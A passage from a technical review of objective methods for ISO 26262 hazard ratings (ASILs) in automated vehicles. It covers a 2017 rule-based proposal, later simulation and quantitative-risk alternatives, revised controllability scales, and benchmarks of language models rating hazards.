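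At the end, each group answered two questions. All three said the discussion had varied with the people taking part, because they brought different perspectives. One group attributed this to experience and earlier training. Another said that experts from different cultures saw severity and exposure differently, and that they needed to know where the product would be used. This is especially plausible for exposure, because a pod in a busy pedestrian zone encounters people far more often than one on a separate track.

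The other question was whether rules based on parameters could make hazard analysis more objective. Two groups said yes, but wanted the authors to recalibrate some of the rules and provide more examples and instructions. The third disagreed, saying that the rules, the parameters and the relationships between them were still open to interpretation. The two positive answers are weaker support for these particular rules than they seem, because the question was about what rules could do in general, and a person could find these ones confusing and still answer yes.

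The workshop did not test whether the ratings were correct, which the authors left to later work. Because the experts were told not to question the rules, their doubts about particular entries could not affect the ratings. Two groups moved from S3 to the less cautious S2 for the pedestrian event, but the workshop doesn't show whether S2 was the better rating. The authors could at least have compared the results with the UK Autodrive experts' ratings of the same two events, but they do not report those ratings.

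Their validation plan also has a weakness. They intended to ask experts in later workshops for feedback on the rules and to recalibrate until the ratings converged fully. This feedback could expose some bad entries, but full agreement is the wrong stopping point because experts can agree on a mistaken threshold. Injury data or braking trials would be a better check.

### The workshops that followed

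The authors announced further workshops with a large number of experts "in the coming months". At least one was already being planned when the paper appeared. Automotive IQ's *WORKSHOP INVITATION* (2017), dated 16 February, invited functional safety experts to a session at an ISO 26262 conference in Frankfurt and listed Khastgir as one of two contacts. It promised a version of the rules recalibrated using feedback from the previous workshop. One of the session's stated aims was to establish the validity of the approach.

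The format was again four rounds of 25 minutes, with rules only in the last two and new groups after the first and third. Because the organisers had no comparison group that worked without the rules throughout, even a large improvement in Frankfurt would have been hard to attribute to the rules.

Automotive IQ called the session the fourth in a series and said earlier ones had been held in North America and Sweden. The journal paper reports results from only one workshop. If three had already taken place, results from the other two would help show whether the agreement on the braking event was typical or due to chance.

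Neither results from Frankfurt nor the recalibrated rules appear to have been published. The October 2017 paper by Khastgir and colleagues on the vehicle that rates its own situation contains no new workshop data, and its sample table is the original severity table for pedestrians. In *The Science of Testing* (April 2018), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues turned to a different problem, finding test scenarios that reveal how an automated system can fail. The abstract of Khastgir's thesis, *Testing automated driving systems to calibrate drivers’ trust*, lists the rule-set as a contribution and a way to make hazard classification reliable, but mentions no further trial with experts.

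## How was the proposal received, and what has been tried since?

Later researchers have mostly used the 2017 paper by Khastgir and colleagues for its criticism of ISO 26262, and few have tried its rules. Coventry University's research portal lists 60 Scopus citations for the paper, but that count does not distinguish authors who accepted its argument from those who only listed it as related work.

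### What other researchers took from the paper

Schranner and colleagues examine how a manufacturer can carry out one hazard analysis for many variants of a car. They repeat the 2017 paper's criticism of ISO 26262 but propose a different remedy. They argue that analysts should rate pessimistically because experts disagree even when they have good tables. The standard's 2018 edition already requires this where there is reasonable doubt.

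They therefore calculate which variant behaves worst and rate only that one. In one of their cases, a fault delivers full engine torque in a slippery 90-degree bend at about 12 km/h. They add the square of the force that accelerates the car to the square of the force that holds it in the bend, then divide by the square of the available grip. If the result is above 1, the wheels slide, and the variant with the highest result is the worst. Experts still choose the classes, however. Pessimism narrows the spread of their ratings only if they agree on when a doubt is reasonable. It also makes development more expensive, which strengthens the motive to rate low.

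Engineers working on another driverless vehicle had independently reached a similar view of the problem. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues published their complete ratings, which companies rarely do, in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017). Their unmanned vehicle follows a maintenance vehicle along the hard shoulder of German motorways at up to 12 km/h. The team relied entirely on expert knowledge to rate severity and controllability, and could support only a few aspects of exposure with investigations. The SAE guide, J2980, helped little because it does not consider driving on the hard shoulder. They concluded that the field had to discuss methods for "objectification of the parameters", but did not propose one.

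Their analysis also shows that a rating can depend on how the team divides the faults, a difficulty that such methods would not remove. The team at first rated the goal of keeping the vehicle from crossing the hard-shoulder marking as high as ASIL D. They then separated steering faults that exceed the vehicle's specified steering angle from faults that stay within it. A smaller angle takes the vehicle into the next lane more slowly, so other drivers have more time to react. The team therefore assigned ASIL D to the goal of limiting the steering angle and lowered the original goal to ASIL B. A team that had not thought of this division would have kept the higher rating, and could not have derived the division from a table of speeds and distances.

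### Replacing the imagined scene with a simulation

Published uses of the rules themselves seem to be rare. The clearest is Sini and Violante's *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis* (2020), which adapted the severity rules to an automatic emergency braking system that fails to brake. They simulated twelve scenarios from European and American test procedures, with the braking system switched off and a driver who never brakes. Software then classified each crash by two numbers.

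| Relative speed at impact | Severity | Time to collision | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 21 km/h | S0 | (not used) | C0 |
| 21 to under 26 km/h | S1 | 4 s or more | C1 |
| 26 to under 36 km/h | S2 | 3 to under 4 s | C2 |
| 36 km/h or more | S3 | Under 3 s | C3 |

They manually set exposure to E4 for every scenario. Seven scenarios were rated ASIL B, three QM, one ASIL A and one ASIL D.

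Simulation deals with a problem from the 2017 workshop, where each group had to invent its own speeds and distances, but the thresholds are still sharp. The ASIL A scenario had a time to collision of 3.8 seconds, and another 0.2 seconds would have changed its rating to QM.

The last step also depended on judgement. In the ASIL D scenario, a car is following another at 50 km/h, 12 m behind, when the one in front brakes hard. Sini and Violante set this result aside because the driver had chosen to follow too closely, and they gave the safety goal ASIL B, even though they call the driver's behaviour predictable misuse. According to Schranner and colleagues, the 2018 edition lists failure to keep the required distance as an example of the reasonably foreseeable misuse that analysts should consider, and it assigns a combined safety goal the highest ASIL among its events. By that reading, the goal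 should have had ASIL D. Two teams could accept every number from the simulator and still disagree about which events count. The claim that the method makes ratings more repeatable is also untested, since no second team applied it.

Other researchers have taken simulation further without using the 2017 rules. Barreto and Bachir (2020), in *SAHARA*, also start from the complaint that different teams rate the same risk differently. Their method turns a written description of a hazardous situation into a simulation, then checks the vehicle's behaviour against formal conditions to estimate all three ratings, including exposure. *Machine Learning-based Fault Injection* extends this method by choosing more selectively which faults to simulate, and gives engineers a suggested classification. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment beyond ISO 26262* (2018) separately tries to keep the analysis of automated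 driving manageable by describing hazards with parameters.

There is no sign that the 2017 rules changed any standard. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added no comparable method, and Schranner and colleagues still found that it lacked a truly objective one. J2980 probably influenced the rules rather than the reverse, because Sini and Violante describe the 2017 severity tables as based on the table in J2980.

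### Are the scales themselves at fault?

Better rules for choosing a class help only if the classes have clear meanings, and Krisper (2021) argues in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that they do not. An ordinal scale ranks things without fixing the distance between them, so adding its numbers, as the ASIL table in effect does, has no mathematical basis.

Exposure is Krisper's main example from ISO 26262, because analysts can measure it either by how often a situation occurs or by what share of driving time it takes up. A level crossing that a commuter drives over on every trip has an exposure of E4 by frequency but a far lower one by duration, since the car spends only a few seconds on the rails. The boundaries between the frequency classes are also vague. E2 means a few times a year for "the great majority of drivers" and E3 means once a month or more for "an average driver",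 so it is unclear which class six times a year belongs to and whether a great majority is 51% or 99%.

Krisper takes another example from earlier critics of risk matrices, the tables that combine such scales. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard ranks the second as the higher risk because each spill is worse, but the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. Analysts could all apply the matrix correctly and agree, yet first fix the leak that spills less fuel.

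Krisper would replace the classes with ranges of actual values and combine them by simulating many possible outcomes. This would keep information that is lost when values are sorted into classes, so a pod at 17 km/h would no longer look very different from one at 16 km/h. It would not make experts agree, though, because someone still has to estimate the ranges. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers had already found that teams reach significantly different results even with fully quantitative methods.

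### Setting a budget for harm

A group from a Swedish research institute and companies developing automated vehicles would give up rating situations altogether. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, argue that the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 suits a system that helps a driver, but not one that decides for itself how to drive. They have four objections:

- An automated vehicle can meet a virtually unlimited number of situations, so nobody can show that the list is complete.
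- The vehicle's own decisions affect which situations it meets, so exposure is partly a result of the design.
- A fault may or may not be a hazard, depending on how the vehicle adapts to it.
- A single exposure rating ignores differences between places and times, such as how often there is snow on the road.

Their braking example illustrates the second and third objections. If a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s², a human driver who expects more may hit someone. An automated vehicle that detects the limit can slow down and leave a larger gap, so it seldom needs to brake harder than that. Engineers who rate exposure before settling the driving style are therefore assuming part of the answer. The same objection applies to the 2017 rules, whose tables treat speed and distance as given although the pod largely controls both.

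The alternative is a budget. Developers first decide how often each class of harm may occur at most, then divide all possible incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian at under 10 km/h. Each type becomes a safety goal with its own maximum frequency. For every class of harm *j*, the contributions of all *n* incident types have to stay below the limit:

*f*(*j*,1) + *f*(*j*,2) + … + *f*(*j*,*n*) < *F*(*j*)

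Here *f*(*j*,*k*) is how often incidents of type *k* cause harm of class *j*, and *F*(*j*) is the acceptable total for that class. Suppose 70% of slow collisions with pedestrians cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones, a split that Warg and colleagues use as an illustration. If the norm allowed 10 incidents with light injuries and 4 with moderate injuries per billion hours (invented figures), a limit of 10 slow collisions over the same period would use up 7 of the light-injury incidents and 3 of the moderate ones, leaving 3 and 1 for all other types of incident combined.

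This removes the argument over exposure classes and gives "safe enough" a definite meaning. Harder questions remain about who sets the limits, which the proposal does not say, and how to prove that a vehicle stays within them when the worst incidents are very rare. Teams could also disagree about the 70% and 30%. Warg and colleagues recognise that an explicit allowance for deaths will be controversial, and that a vehicle could stay within its total even if most of the victims were children. They consider this hardly acceptable, so the budget also needs limits on who bears the risk.

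They also criticise the framework by Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues in which a vehicle computes an ASIL while driving. They think it and similar proposals lack a clear goal for what a safe system is. The criticism is fair, because the car in the 2017 example moves from ASIL D to ASIL B and the framework gives no reason to stop there rather than continue to A.

### Controllability without a driver

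Other researchers keep the three ratings and try to revise controllability, the one that automation affects most. Monkhouse's thesis, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022), used a workshop to find that controllability needed re-examining where a driver and a vehicle share control. The thesis develops a method for finding the causes of hazards rather than a new rating scale. Monkhouse had earlier worked with Khastgir and Dhadyalla on a 2017 conference paper about functional safety experts' concerns over vehicle autonomy.

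Shinde and colleagues do propose a scale, for vehicles with no driver at all. They split controllability into two parts. Transferability (T) is how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. It runs from T0, a seamless backup, to T3, no usable backup. Predictability (P) is how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do, from P0 (best) to P3 (worst). The combined class is:

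*C* = min(3, *T* + *Δ*)

The penalty *Δ* is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. Taking the minimum caps the result at C3, the top of the standard's scale.

| Transferability | With P0 or P1 | With P2 | With P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | C0 | C1 | C2 |
| T1 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| T2 | C2 | C3 | C3 |
| T3 | C3 | C3 | C3 |

A vehicle with T1 and P2 gets C2, which would mean ASIL C for an event with S3 and E4. If its designers made its movements easier to anticipate and it reached P1, it would get C1 and the event would be ASIL B. Shinde and colleagues offer this value as supplementary evidence and do not want engineers to substitute it for the official rating.

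The predictability class comes from four measurements: whether the vehicle moves as people would expect in that setting, how clearly it reveals its intention, whether its signals match its movements, and how often it brakes or swerves for no visible reason. The worst of the four decides the class. Clarity of intention is 1 minus the ratio of the observer's uncertainty to the greatest possible uncertainty. The score is 0 if a pedestrian thinks a car is equally likely to turn or go straight, and about 0.53 if the pedestrian is 90% sure that it will turn. The pedestrian also has to recognize the right intention early enough to react.

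This again accounts for whether a person in the road can step aside, which the 2017 rules leave out. But the formula is a convention. Shinde and colleagues call it illustrative and list alternatives, including one that takes the worse of T and P. These two formulas disagree by one class in four of the sixteen combinations. With T0 and P2, for example, the first formula gives C1 and the alternative gives C2. The thresholds behind T and P also need calibration for each kind of vehicle and setting, so two companies could use the same formula and still get different classes.

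### Language models as raters

If experts are slow and inconsistent, a language model might do some of the work. Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, built a system that drafts each step of the hazard analysis for an engineer to correct. They compared it with a manual analysis of automatic emergency braking and reported that it saved time and covered more hazards. Neither result shows whether the system's ratings are consistent or correct.

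*SAFARI*, a benchmark of 3,000 cases from industrial projects, tests the ratings directly. All the cases involve a vehicle that produces drive force when it should not. Nine language models each rated 1,000 of them in two set-ups, one with three worked examples and one with the same examples plus an instruction to write out their reasoning first.

The main score is macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the true cases that it found. Macro-F1 averages these values, so a rare class counts as much as a common one, which matters because QM dominates the data. A perfect score is 1. The set-up with the most correct ASILs was right 53% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.247.

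The researchers also wrote a few simple rules for comparison, which are different from the 2017 rules. Severity depends on the difference in speed, except that pedestrians and cyclists always get S3. Exposure depends on road type, weather and visibility. Controllability depends on whether there is a driver and how close the other road user is.

| Rating | Best model's macro-F1 | Simple rules' macro-F1 | Model set-ups the rules beat |
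|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The severity result is the most encouraging one for rating by rule, since a rule based on a single speed difference did better than most of the models. The controllability rules beat 13 set-ups, but mainly because the models did so badly. The rules can only give C0 or C2, so they misrate every event that the experts rated C1.

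Asking the models to reason in writing made their mistakes more dangerous. When they saw only examples, they wrongly gave QM to 14.9% of the events that should have had an ASIL. This rose to 41.0% when they also wrote out their reasoning. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures describe only the nine models tested, not current ones.

All the scores measure agreement with experts, who could be wrong. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest. This result is not comparable with the much lower agreement at the 2017 workshop. The reviewers had trained together on the definitions and on difficult cases, and they checked existing analyses that already specified speeds and positions, while the workshop groups started with a one-line description.

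In one case, whether a rating counts as an error depends on the reference used. A car is slowing down at 40 km/h, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 m ahead. The experts chose C1, which led to ASIL B. A model chose C3, which led to ASIL D, and the researchers counted this as an error because the model had overlooked the distance. At a constant 40 km/h, the car would arrive in just under 3 seconds. For that time and distance, the pod's table gives C1, as the experts did, while the threshold used by Sini and Violante gives C3, as the model did. Neither rule was designed for this event, but both are objective and based on time to collision, and they differ by two classes.

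Two of the 2017 authors have since worked with language models as well. Sivencrona joined Nouri and colleagues in a 2024 paper on using them to write safety requirements for autonomous driving. Khastgir joined Qi and colleagues in a 2025 case study of ChatGPT in System-Theoretic Process Analysis. This method looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system and does not use severity, exposure or controllability classes.
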